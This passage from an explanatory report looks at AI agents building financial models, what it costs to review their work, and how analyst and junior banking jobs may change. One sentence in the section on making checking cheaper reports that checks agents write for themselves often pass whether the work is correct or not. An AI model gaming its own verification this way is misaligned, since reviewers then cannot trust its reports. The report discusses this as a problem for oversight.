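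Koijen and Levy also warn that prices adjust as investors adopt AI, which may eliminate the patterns an AI system has learned to use. A strategy can pass a valid test on new data and still stop working once competitors copy it.

The advantage can't vanish entirely. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if nobody could profit from analysis, nobody would pay for it, and prices would become less accurate until analysis was profitable again. Their argument implies that the remaining profit should roughly cover the cost of the analysis, so it may be very small when an agent can do the work for ten cents.

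Shared mistakes could leave more room for profit. Given the two models' accuracy and how often they disagreed, both must have been wrong in about 37% of cases. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong in only about 16%. Many of the cases both models got wrong were probably unpredictable for anyone. But if most investors rely on similar models, some prices will reflect the same error, and an analyst who spots it can profit.

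### Private data, access and judgment

People who expect analysts to keep an advantage usually cite judgment, contact with a company's managers, and information that competitors' models don't have.

The best evidence on exclusive data comes from satellite images of shop car parks, which show how busy a chain is before it reports its sales. Cao and colleagues compared analysts with their program before and after such images became available for particular companies. Analysts improved relative to the program, which didn't use the images, mostly at brokerage firms that had hired people with AI skills. The advantage came from having both the data and the means to process them, and it probably shrinks as more firms buy the same images.

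Access to managers is harder to evaluate, because the survey by Brown and colleagues shows only that sell-side analysts find private conversations with management useful. The law also limits what managers can say in them. Since 2000, the US rule Regulation FD has generally prohibited companies from giving selected people important information before the public gets it. An analyst can still ask a manager to explain a confusing figure, but an agent reading the same filing can't unless someone arranges it.

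*Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?* (Ye, 2025) compares human and machine earnings forecasts across 47 stock markets from 1985 to 2024. Human forecasts were more accurate relative to machine forecasts where data were richer, companies were more transparent and access to information was better. This indirectly supports the idea that analysts make good use of access, but countries with open companies may also have better-trained analysts or stronger brokerage firms, which could explain the result.

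It also seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues, who found that their program did best when public information was plentiful. But Yuhan Ye compares earnings forecasts between countries, while Cao and colleagues compare price forecasts for companies in a single database. Within one market, machines may have an advantage on companies with many filings, even if people do better overall in the best-informed markets.

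Adding analysts' forecasts improved Cao and colleagues' program every year, which is the clearest evidence that human judgment helps. The analysts must have known something that was missing from the program's data. They did best with small companies, companies whose shares trade rarely, and industries in trouble. The published version (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also lists companies whose value lies in intangible assets, such as research or a strong team. Past figures are a poor guide in such cases, and experience of the industry helps.

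That advantage may have shrunk since 2018, when the data end. Cao and colleagues said the program struggled with rare events, such as an industry recession, because machine-learning models at the time could not reason. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy suffered less than the specialised neural network's when companies were small, had volatile earnings or were losing money, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its general knowledge of business. Its accuracy still dropped in 2008 and 2020, when an analyst's judgment would have been most useful.

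## What it costs to check the work

An agent can build a financial model for about $16, but someone then has to check it. If checking takes as long as an analyst would need to build the model, the firm saves nothing. The amount of checking needed depends on how often people's own spreadsheets are wrong, because the agent only has to do as well as the analyst who would otherwise do the job.

### Errors in spreadsheets that people build

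Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, compiles 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. They made mistakes in 3.9% of cells on average. Panko also lists 85 spreadsheets in real use that auditors inspected closely, and 94% contained errors.

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, doubted part of this evidence. Panko had estimated an error rate of 5.2% of formula cells in working spreadsheets, but most of the sample came from reviews of early drafts, which their builders later revised six times on average. Without those drafts, the rate was 1.3%. Powell and colleagues then audited 50 workbooks and found wrong results in 0.87% of formula cells, but 86% of the workbooks had at least one. In the worst workbook, 17% of the formulas were wrong.

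News reports in 2024 repeated the 94% figure without adding new audits. They were based on *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2024), which reviews earlier research.

A workbook with a wrong formula can still give the right answer. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) reports an audit of 25 workbooks in which the researchers discussed every suspicious cell with the workbook's builder. They confirmed 117 errors, 70 of which changed a number. Most of the changes were under 10%, but the largest was over $100 million. All five workbooks from one small consulting company had no errors.

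Auditors have also estimated how often an error is disastrous. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets in financial reporting, cites two professional spreadsheet auditors who put the share with a "show stopper" error at about 5%. The human error rate therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as an error:

| What counts as a failure | Share of workbooks |
|---|---|
| A wrong result or a risky practice, such as a number typed into a formula | 94% of 50 |
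| A wrong result in at least one formula | 86% of 50 |
| An error that the builder confirmed | 64% of 25 |
| A confirmed error that changed a number | 44% of 25 |
| A "show stopper" | about 5% (auditors' estimate) |

The most accurate agent in the test by Poeltl and colleagues gave at least one wrong answer in 41% of the harder tasks. This figure and the 44% from Powell and colleagues measure different things. Poeltl and colleagues compared each answer with a known solution, so they caught every misreading of the instructions. Powell and colleagues started from the finished workbook and expected to miss cases where the builder had misunderstood the problem.

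### How many errors a reviewer finds

People are much worse at finding spreadsheet errors than at avoiding them. Panko reports that reviewers found 60% of the errors on average in nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. Most of these experiments used errors that researchers had planted. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used errors that students had made naturally, and reviewers did about as well.

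The type of error matters a lot. Reviewers find close to 90% of typing errors and wrong cell references in short formulas, but far fewer errors of logic, omissions and mistakes in long formulas, according to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008). Software has different strengths. Aurigemma and Panko describe an experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 people and 11 checking tools looked for the same planted errors:

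| Planted error | Found by people | Found by software |
|---|---|---|
| A number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| A formula that adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| A typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| A sum that includes extra cells | 57% | 9% |
| A formula that leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |

The first row is the error that hid West's 44 in the sales file. Running the software first would catch it in seconds, but the software can't replace the reviewer, because Excel's built-in checker and a commercial tool flagged almost nothing useful when tested on the students' natural errors.

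A thorough review takes much longer than a manager's read-through. Aurigemma and Panko cite audits at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam that typically took 25 to 75 hours for a moderately sized spreadsheet. In commercial inspections that one of them had worked on, a team of three to five people spent about 50 hours each.

### When delegation pays

A firm saves money by delegating a model to an agent if

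```
run + review + e × d × fix + e × (1 − d) × loss  <  human + h × loss
```

Here *e* is the share of the agent's models that are wrong, *d* is the share of those the reviewer catches, and *h* is the share of the human's models that stay wrong. "Loss" is the average amount a missed error costs the firm.

The following numbers are illustrative. Each agent run costs $16, about what Claude Fable 5.1 cost per task in Vals AI's modelling test. An analyst's time costs $75 an hour. Building a model by hand takes five hours ($375), while reviewing the agent's version takes two hours ($150) and fixing it takes another two ($150). The agent gets 40% of models wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those, which leaves 8% of all models wrong. An analyst working by hand leaves 5% wrong.

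| | Agent and reviewer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | $16 | $375 |
| Review | $150 | – |
| Fixing the errors caught | $48 | – |
| Missed errors, at $2,000 each | $160 | $100 |
| **Total** | **$374** | **$475** |
| Missed errors, at $20,000 each | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,814** | **$1,375** |

The agent is cheaper than the human only when a missed error costs less than about $5,400. A firm might therefore use the agent for a first look at 20 possible investments but not for the model behind a final bid.

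This comparison is unfair to the agent because the human's 5% is the auditors' figure for disastrous errors, while the agent's 40% is close to its rate for any wrong answer. If the human left more than 8% wrong, counting any wrong answer, the agent would be cheaper whatever a missed error cost. However, the assumed 80% catch rate is generous to the agent. If the reviewer caught only 60%, as in the experiments, the agent's route would cost $522 when a missed error costs $2,000, and the human would be cheaper even in that case.

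If a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong models, an agent would have to get at least 87.5% of its models right to leave no more than 5% wrong after review. If the reviewer catches 80%, the agent would have to get at least 75% right.

The example also compares reviewed work with unreviewed work, although most firms check an analyst's models too. Adding reviews changes the result:

| Route | Left wrong | Total at $2,000 per missed error | Total at $20,000 |
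|---|---|---|---|
| Human, no review | 5% | $475 | $1,375 |
| Human, one review | 1% | $551 | $731 |
| Agent, one review | 8% | $374 | $1,814 |
| Agent, two reviews | 1.6% | $406 | $694 |

When errors are expensive, a second review of the agent's model saves over $1,100, which makes the agent slightly cheaper than a human whose work gets one review. This assumes that the second reviewer catches 80% of the errors the first one missed. The second reviewer would probably catch fewer, because the errors that remain after a first review are the hard ones to find.

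If agents improve enough, some reviews would cost more than they save. With the same reviewer, this would happen once the agent gets fewer than about 10% of models wrong if a missed error costs $2,000, or fewer than about 1% if it costs $20,000.

### Why checking can take as long as doing

A wrong number usually looks like a correct one. For example, a share value of $6.50 does not show that the growth rate behind it came from the wrong scenario. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a silent failure in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*. They add that even a visible error is often a later symptom that gives little indication of which step caused it.

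The surest way to check a result is to compare it with the correct one. For a complicated spreadsheet, this may require the reviewer to do the whole job again. Aurigemma and Panko point out that the only way to get the correct result may be to build a second spreadsheet.

Reading the formulas is quicker only if they are easy to follow, and agents sometimes fill thousands of cells with long nested ones. A reviewer has to work out why each formula is there, which an analyst who built the financial model would remember, and also notice what is missing, such as a credit line that the model never uses.

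Reviewers also tend to trust work that looks finished. In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), a system that helps people build spreadsheets, participants did very little testing, and evaluators later found wrong formulas in their workbooks. People may believe they check more than they do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, which is a low standard for a valuation.

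### What happens when reviewers are warned

Carelessness is only part of the problem. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-made analyses of a television company's sales. Every task had a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three participants who were best at finding flaws earned a bonus. Participants didn't need to know how to program because they read plain-language explanations instead of code.

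No flaw was obvious to all ten participants, and there were some that no one noticed, even though they could have led to bad decisions. Most participants missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which marketing staff would normally think of at once. In another task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed.

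Virk and Liu then ran a second survey that divided the explanations into clear steps. This time eight of nine people noticed the untested prices. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine did, perhaps because the technical alternatives distracted them. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, but the groups were too small to be sure. The participants weren't financial analysts, who would probably do better on a valuation.

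*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested an Excel agent that pauses after each important step, shows the formula and the cells it affects, and lets the user correct that step alone. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used this agent for one task and an ordinary agent for another. They found 2.12 problems per session and completed 53% of the requirements with the pausing agent, compared with 1.75 problems and 50% with the ordinary one. With only 16 people, differences that small could easily be chance. Participants understood the pausing agent's work better, giving clearly fuller explanations of what it had done. One of them said that trusting the agent more made thorough checking feel less necessary, which could cancel out part of the benefit.

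*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares ways of helping people verify AI answers about documents. People who saw the document and an explanation written by a language model relied more on the answers and missed more errors than people who saw only the document. A reviewer is therefore probably better off with the page of the filing that a number came from than with an explanation of why the number is right.

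### Ways to make checking cheaper

If the agent leaves its code or live formulas, a reviewer can change an input, rerun the calculation and see whether the result changes as it should. Software can also check every formula for known faults. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes running such checks on AI output before the user sees it and sending failures back to the AI. Several of the criteria in *MBABench-2.0* are well suited to automatic checking, such as that subtotals add up to their totals and that no cell shows an unresolved warning. The checks have to come from outside the agent, because those that agents write for themselves often pass whether or not the work is correct.

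**A model can link each figure to its source.** In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to do this as it works. Software records which data went into each calculated value. The model links each statement to one of these values and, when it draws a conclusion, records which earlier statements support that conclusion. A reader can then trace "revenue grew 12.3%" back to the rows it came from.

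A language model acting as judge could trace 87.6% of VeriGraph's claims to evidence, compared with 78.5% for the best other agent, which ran on GPT-5.4. VeriGraph's overall accuracy was about the same as that of an agent running on the much larger Claude Opus 4.5. But with the extra checks, practice runs during training used about 1.3 times as many resources, and VeriGraph's research reports scored lower for content than those of several larger models. Jin and colleagues didn't measure how much time the links to evidence would save a human reviewer.

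A number can link to its source and still be the wrong number to use. The 4% growth rate in the DCF example would link correctly to the optimistic scenario. A version of VeriGraph that skipped part of the training traced 95% of its claims but scored only 6% on a test of questions about tables.

Having a second agent do the work independently costs another $16 and lets a reviewer start where the two workbooks disagree. This comparison misses mistakes that both agents make. In the test by Poeltl and colleagues, for example, seven agents gave the same wrong figure for share capital.

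A second model can also review the work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which human reviewers also find hard to spot. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would take up reviewers' time.

The evidence on spreadsheets is thinner. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 errors in a small workbook about a chip factory, while GPT-4o mini found two. Finding and repairing errors in large financial workbooks was much harder for the models in SpreadsheetBench 2.

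*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, a system that checks an agent's operations against the data already observed, so that it can stop a doubtful step before it affects later ones. If the agent filters a table for "United States" but a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", an ordinary program would return an empty table. RADAR rejects the filter and shows the agent the list. It also blocks the agent from combining two top-five rankings without a rule for pairing them, because doing so would produce 25 rows instead of five.

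Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with an earlier system, DS-STAR, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks. Both used the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without a warning | 405 | 289 |
| No usable answer | 84 | 24 |
| Silently wrong, as a share of answers delivered | 41.8% | 28.1% |

The checks didn't make the work more expensive. On one set of 104 tasks, RADAR cost $1.16 in total, compared with $3.47 for DS-STAR, and was more than three times as fast. It scored 5.5 points lower on DABstep's easy questions but more than doubled the score on the hard ones.

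Even so, more than a quarter of RADAR's answers were wrong with no sign of an error, counting only answers that earned no points. Errors in combining and reshaping data fell from 12.4% of answers to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can check whether "United States" appears in a column, but not whether the manager wanted only retail customers.

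Despite the paper's title, RADAR usually makes the agent try again instead of handing the problem to a person. An agent could avoid some of the remaining errors by asking the manager a question like "does this include transfers between regions?", which would take a minute to answer. Zhou and colleagues list the failure to ask such questions among the main unsolved problems with data agents.

These methods affect the delegation rule by lowering the cost of a review, raising the share of errors caught or preventing errors. They work best on mechanical faults, so reviewers can spend most of their time checking whether the agent understood the assignment, used the right sources and left anything out.

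### Who answers for an error

In the US, Regulation Analyst Certification, which the SEC adopted in 2003, requires analysts who publish securities research to certify in the report that it accurately reflects their personal views, and to disclose whether any of their pay was tied to those views. The certification is about honesty, so an accidental formula error doesn't necessarily make it false. But analysts have to form those views before they can honestly certify them, which takes more than skimming an agent's draft.

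FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires the people primarily responsible for a firm's equity research to register and pass exams. A qualified supervisor generally has to approve a report before the firm publishes it. An AI agent can do much of the preparation, but it can't register or approve the report in the supervisor's place.

Banks also have regulatory reasons to check the work. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, called for informed people independent of a model's builders to challenge it, even if the bank bought the model from a vendor. A bank has to consult the version now in force to see whether it applies to a language model, the workbook an agent builds, or both.

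A client who loses money because of a wrong number will normally hold the firm that supplied it responsible. The firm might recover some of the loss from the software vendor, depending on the contract, but the vendors' warnings to check all results would make that harder. The firm should therefore include legal costs and lost clients in the "loss" part of the delegation rule.

The certification rule also limits how short the review can be. Even if an agent never made a mistake, the analyst would need time to understand the financial model well enough to sign the report and defend it to a client.

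## From automated tasks to analysts' jobs

An analyst who signs a research report and defends it to clients still has a job, even if an agent built the financial model behind it. The number of such analysts a firm needs may fall or rise, depending mainly on how much of their time the agent saves and how much more analysis people want.

### How automating tasks changes a job

Economists often treat a job as a set of tasks and ask which of them a machine can do more cheaply than a person. Grennan and Michaely apply this task model to stock analysts. If an analyst's only task were to predict share prices, a machine that predicted them better would replace the analyst. When a job has many tasks, other effects can offset the work lost to machines. Industrial robots replaced workers at particular tasks but also made products cheaper, which raised demand for the work that robots couldn't do. Firms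 that bought robots early could also take business from competitors and hire more people.

Suppose an agent does the tasks that fill 60% of an analyst's 40-hour week, without using any of the analyst's time, and nothing can speed up the rest. A piece of research that took the analyst 40 hours now takes 16, so the analyst can produce at most 2.5 times as much. A faster agent wouldn't raise that limit, because the analyst would still spend 16 hours on meetings, phone calls and decisions. If the analyst also spends four hours per piece checking the agent's work, output is only twice what it was before, and with eight hours of checking, 1.7 times.

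An agent that takes over a share s of the work can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). This limit is 2.5 at 60%, 5 at 80% and 10 at 90%, so automating the last few tasks raises it far more than automating the first few.

A firm with 100 analysts now needs only 40 of them to produce the same amount of research, but it needs all 100 to produce 2.5 times as much. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. At an elasticity of 1, total spending stays the same, so buyers purchase 2.5 times as much when the price falls by 60%. The table assumes that the price of research falls in line with the time analysts spend on it and that their pay doesn't change.

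| Elasticity of demand | Research that clients want (before: 100) | Analysts needed (before: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 158 | 63 |
| 1 | 250 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 395 | 158 |

Nobody has a good estimate of this number for securities research. There is certainly room for more research. An analyst who follows eight or nine companies could follow about 21 at 2.5 times the output, and many small listed companies have few or no analysts following them. But brokerage firms earn money from research mainly through clients' trades, and Grennan and Michaely note that most of these firms treat the research department as a cost. If a firm can produce each report for less, it may cut its research spending instead of publishing more, unless the extra reports bring in extra trades. Extra analysis is also worth less to investors when their competitors have the same analysis.

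### Why the remaining steps can become more valuable

The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 O-ring theory of production after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. In this theory, one bad step can ruin the whole product, so the quality of each step multiplies the value of the others.

For example, an agent might build the workbook for a valuation and an analyst choose the assumptions. The valuation is worth $10,000 to the client if it is sound and nothing if it isn't.

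| | Analyst right 80% of the time | Analyst right 90% of the time | Value of the better analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's workbook right 60% of the time | $4,800 | $5,400 | $600 |
| Agent's workbook right 95% of the time | $7,600 | $8,550 | $950 |

The better agent makes good judgment more valuable, because workbook errors ruin fewer valuations that rest on good assumptions. The analyst can also use the time saved to improve those assumptions instead of producing more valuations.

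The argument applies only while analysts do something the agent can't. If the next agent chooses assumptions as well as they do, the $950 disappears. Even if their step becomes more valuable, analysts may not earn more, because pay depends on how many people can do the step. Clients may also skip it. Grennan and Michaely contrast medicine, where doctors have the final say on what AI finds, with finance, where anybody can trade on a prediction without asking an expert first.

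### What analysts did when earlier AI arrived

Grennan and Michaely also tested these ideas on analysts at brokerage firms before ChatGPT existed. They measured each stock's exposure to AI by the volume of social media posts about it, because an investment tool from TipRanks processes those posts to rate stocks. Apple, Facebook and Tesla attracted about 100 times as many posts as Starbucks or Coca-Cola. They classed stocks in the top quarter as highly exposed, and the average analyst covered two of them.

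Popular stocks differ from others in many ways, so a simple comparison could mislead. To avoid this problem, Grennan and Michaely used differences in the length of newspaper headlines. Editors have to fit headlines into the space that advertisements leave, and companies with short headlines attract more social media posts. Headline length has almost nothing to do with a company's business, so the business probably doesn't explain any effect of these extra posts on analysts.

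| When analysts' stocks were more exposed to AI | Usual rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts leaving the profession, per quarter | 3.9% | 15% higher, or about 4.5% |
| Highly accurate analysts leaving, per quarter | 0.7% | 60% higher, or about 1.1% |
| Analysts dropping highly exposed stocks | | 10% higher |
| Analysts starting to cover highly exposed stocks | | 7% lower |
| Analysts attending meetings with managers and investors | | 25% higher |

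Analysts who stayed did more of the work that a machine couldn't do. They asked more questions on earnings calls, and more complicated ones, with less about sales and profits and more about things that are hard to measure, such as a company's brand. Their forecasts became more accurate and less biased. Analysts who left were more likely to move into jobs that depend on communication, such as investor relations.

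This fits the idea that automation pushes people towards the remaining tasks and improves the product, but it fits much less well with the hope of higher pay. Share prices reacted less to analysts' recommendations on highly exposed stocks. Grennan and Michaely had no direct data on pay, but they infer that the analysts earned less.

The study has some weaknesses as a guide to 2026. The volume of social media posts is an indirect measure of AI, although the results were similar when Grennan and Michaely counted automated downloads of company filings instead. Michaely also holds shares in TipRanks and sits on its board. Most importantly, the AI of that period predicted share prices but couldn't build a workbook or draft a report. Current agents take over different tasks, including many that junior analysts do, so the effects are probably a different size now.

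### What banks are doing with junior jobs

The most alarming figure for 2026 comes from Debasish Patnaik, who leads McKinsey's AI consulting arm. He told Bloomberg in June that banks were cutting their junior analyst classes by as much as two-thirds, according to Fortune's *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026). He named no banks, and two-thirds is the largest cut, not a typical one. McKinsey also sells advice on this kind of change, but its consultants have inside knowledge of many banks, so the claim deserves some weight.

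In November, Davies wrote in *26-year-old JPMorgan analyst is now coming for Citi jobs*, on the recruitment site eFinancialCareers, that graduate hiring hadn't fallen across the industry, but gave no figures either.

The two claims could both be true. If three out of 20 equally large banks cut their graduate intake by two-thirds and the others changed nothing, the industry would hire only 10% fewer graduates, which might not be noticeable from outside. A large cut in one year's intake can also produce a much smaller cut in the number of jobs. Suppose a bank hires 100 juniors a year and keeps each for three years, so it employs 300. If it hires only 33 one year, it will employ 233, a drop of 22%.

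Actual hiring counts from individual banks look more like Davies's account. *Goldman Sachs intern acceptance rate falls below 1% for third straight year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank took 2,500 summer interns in 2026, compared with 2,600 the year before. Goldman also planned to bring in about 2,500 permanent entry-level staff in July. It hired more than 3,000 in 2021, but that was a boom year, and David Solomon, the chief executive, says the current number is in line with hiring before the pandemic. Bank of America was taking 2,000 interns and 2,000 new full-time staff while aiming to keep its total headcount flat, according to *全球大行正“达成共识”* (董), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg story.

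These counts can't answer the question because they combine several kinds of work. Goldman's new staff include people in technology and operations, so the bank could have hired half as many deal analysts and more engineers without changing the total. Separate yearly counts of the juniors each bank hires for research and for deals would be more useful.

Crosman (2026), in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs*, reported in July that banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed AI. In October, Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts, about 5% of its workforce. But according to Cameron (2026), in *AI is coming for bankers*, 60% of the cuts are in support functions, and the executives spoke of needing fewer software developers.

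The case closest to securities analysis is Berenberg, a German private bank that reportedly cut about 30 of its roughly 100 equity researchers in early November (Butcher, 2026, *A bank appears to have fired 30%+ of its London equity research*). A spokesperson linked the changes in team structure to AI. One headhunter told Butcher that juniors would find it harder than seniors to get new jobs.

If an agent with no need for review had taken over 30% of the researchers' work and the bank wanted no more research than before, it would need 30% fewer researchers. But there may be other reasons for the timing of the cuts. From January 2027, a new law removes the limit on compensation for unfair dismissal in Britain, previously £124,000 per person. In *Banks in London are planning rolling job cuts between now and Christmas*, Butcher cites lawyers who told Reuters that this had led to a sharp increase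 in dismissals in finance before the end of the year. Employers also have a reason to blame AI for cuts, since it sounds better to investors than weak business. Cameron reports that companies gave AI as a reason in 21% of US job-cut announcements in 2026, but this figure doesn't measure how often the reason was true.

Official statistics show no collapse in jobs through January 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* puts securities and commodity brokerage jobs in the New York area at 118,200 in September 2025 and 118,800 in January 2026. The count covers every occupation in the industry, from analysts to receptionists, so even a large fall in junior research jobs might not show up in it. It also ends before most of the cuts described here. A later fall wouldn't prove an AI effect, because Wall Street's decline in New York goes back decades, as Vital City points out.

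On trading desks, demand has grown faster than automation. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026) interviewed US brokers in the second quarter, when share trading volume was near a record. About a third already used AI to adjust trading algorithms as they ran, yet 52% expected to hire more people to cover the desk and 48% more trading assistants. Desk staff and trading assistants do different work from research analysts, and brokers could quickly change their plans if trading fell. Still, the replies show that firms can automate tasks and add staff at the same time when they have enough extra business.

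### Tools, opinions and whole projects

Banks are buying the tools. Rogo, a startup whose founders include two former junior bankers, began with a chatbot for bankers and now sells software for financial modelling and deal work. Davies lists Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among its clients, and Citi introduced the software in November. Investors valued the company at $3.75 billion in its latest funding round. Davies thinks the main threat to that valuation is competition from Anthropic, which sells similar tools, rather than reluctance among banks.

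A client list doesn't show how many bankers use a tool, which tasks they use it for, or how much of its output they correct. A bank may buy software for thousands of staff who mainly use it to search old presentations. The purchases show that banks expect to automate some of this work, but they are weak evidence that the banks have done so.

The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a trade body for hedge funds and similar firms, asked people in the industry which profession generative AI would affect least. According to Toulon, in *Portfolio managers are safe from AI. Analysts are not*, 74% chose portfolio managers, who decide what a fund buys and sells. Nobody named portfolio managers as the most exposed. Respondents considered administrative staff the most exposed, with investment analysts close behind.

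The ranking is consistent with the task model, since portfolio managers make the final decisions and analysts prepare the material. But it is only a poll of expectations, and people in senior jobs may overestimate how hard those jobs are to automate. A portfolio manager's decisions are also easier to score than most of an analyst's work, because the fund's returns are visible. That could make those decisions easier to automate once a machine has a long enough track record.

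Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure directly whether AI agents can deliver finished work, which tool sales and polls don't show. They gave agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

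Unlike the tests of spreadsheet work, the index compares agents' work with what a paid person delivered. Its score of 41.3% is therefore a better guide to whether agents can replace people than the 16% pass rate on the 101 financial models. But the index's projects include architecture, animation and product design as well as data analysis, so the score could be much higher or lower for analysts' projects alone.

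Freelance projects are also unusually self-contained. The client writes a brief, the freelancer delivers a file, and the job is over. An analyst, by contrast, updates the same model every quarter, learns from a conversation with a manager that one division is in trouble, and has to explain to a client in March why the January forecast was wrong. Even an agent that scored 100% would show only that a firm could delegate any work it knew how to describe in a brief. People would still have to write the briefs and deal with the clients.

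How quickly the score is rising may matter more than its current level. It rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and the models behind the June reports on hiring were weaker than those available by the end of the year. Banks choose most of their graduate hires many months in advance, so the hiring figures for 2026 mostly reflect models that are now out of date.

### Learning a job that an agent does

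Junior analysts traditionally learn by doing the work that agents now do best. They copy figures out of filings, build models, find that the balance sheet doesn't balance, and gradually learn which numbers look wrong. The AIMA report raises the concern that future portfolio managers will miss this experience. Solomon worries more about juniors not learning than about hiring numbers, according to The News International's *Goldman Sachs CEO says AI is changing work, not eliminating jobs* (2026).

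Patnaik calls banking an apprenticeship business and doubts that banks can get senior judgment by hiring from outside. A single bank can hire a rival's senior staff, but the industry as a whole has none to hire if nobody trained them. About 40% of Goldman Sachs partners joined from university, and many of the others presumably learned the work as juniors elsewhere.

If a bank needs ten new senior bankers a year and one junior in ten stays long enough to become one, it has to hire 100 juniors a year. If it hires only 33, it gets about three senior bankers, unless it persuades three times the share to stay. That might be possible if the work became more interesting, since many juniors leave because of the hours. The bank might also need fewer senior bankers by then.

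Individual managers have little reason to prevent the shortage. Adams (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*, argues that a chief executive who replaces analysts in 2027 improves that year's profit and may have left by 2037, when the bank lacks experienced people. Adams coaches candidates for banking jobs and so benefits when banks hire them, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on that.

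One reply to the training problem is that juniors will do senior work sooner. Adams cites a study by the accounting firm PwC of 2.4 million entry-level jobs in the US. The jobs most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require skills that employers used to expect of senior staff, such as leadership. Openings for these jobs grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while openings for other entry-level jobs fell by 10%. This is the best evidence for the reply, but it covers the whole economy, not analysts in particular. New graduates also don't necessarily have the leadership skills that job advertisements ask for.

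Davies is sceptical about how this would work in a bank, because client meetings are limited in number and senior bankers hesitate to let people speak in them before they have proved themselves. More likely, juniors would stop receiving "pls fix" emails at night and start sending the same instruction to an agent. They would then be reviewing financial models without having built many themselves.

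Reviewing could teach juniors something, particularly if they have to trace each error to its cause. But reviewers most often miss omissions and misunderstandings of the task, and a person who has never modeled a credit line may not notice that the agent left it out. The only sure way to find out is to compare juniors trained each way on the same flawed workbooks, which a large bank could do cheaply.

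Firms could also keep some of the old work as practice. A junior could build 20 five-hour models a year by hand and compare each with an agent's version. Building them would take 100 hours, or $7,500 at $75 an hour, which is small next to a junior banker's salary. This wouldn't reproduce the pressure of a live deal, but much of the old work was formatting, which taught very little about valuation. The training problem is therefore more a reason to change how firms train people than to keep automatable work. It becomes serious if firms automate the work and don't pay for practice to replace it.

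### Forecasts for the next few years

Most bank executives expect fewer jobs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan said AI "will eliminate jobs", and John Waldron, the president of Goldman Sachs, compared employees to a "human assembly line" that is ready for automation. Davies suspects that some people working today will remember 2026 as the last good year, because they will have to build expertise faster than software devalues it. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index supports that worry. Executives also have a reason to sound confident, since they have to justify large AI spending to shareholders. Barclays, for example, promises £1.1 billion of gross savings in 2027.

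Solomon expects a milder decline, in which Goldman's hiring will "contract a little" over three years but the bank will still hire many graduates. Patnaik also expects intakes to shrink but not disappear. Antony Jenkins, a former chief executive of Barclays, doubts that banks will soon run on AI agents and expects many separate uses, each for one function. That would slow the loss of jobs, because a firm saves little on staff when it automates a few tasks and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. Jesse Forster of Crisil Coalition Greenwich thinks judgment and client relationships are becoming more valuable, which is the O-ring argument applied to trading.

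Jeremy Leung, who works on AI at the fund manager T. Rowe Price, expects a smaller number of analysts to have a great deal of influence and standardised systems to do most of the remaining research. In the earlier example, the firm would keep its best 40 analysts and pay them more. The other 60 would lose their jobs, even though the profession's output stayed the same and its average pay rose.

Adams spoke to two bank chief executives who accept that AI makes analysts far more productive. One therefore wants fewer analysts, while the other would hire twice as many if each became twice as productive. Hiring more only makes sense if the bank can find four times as much work for them.

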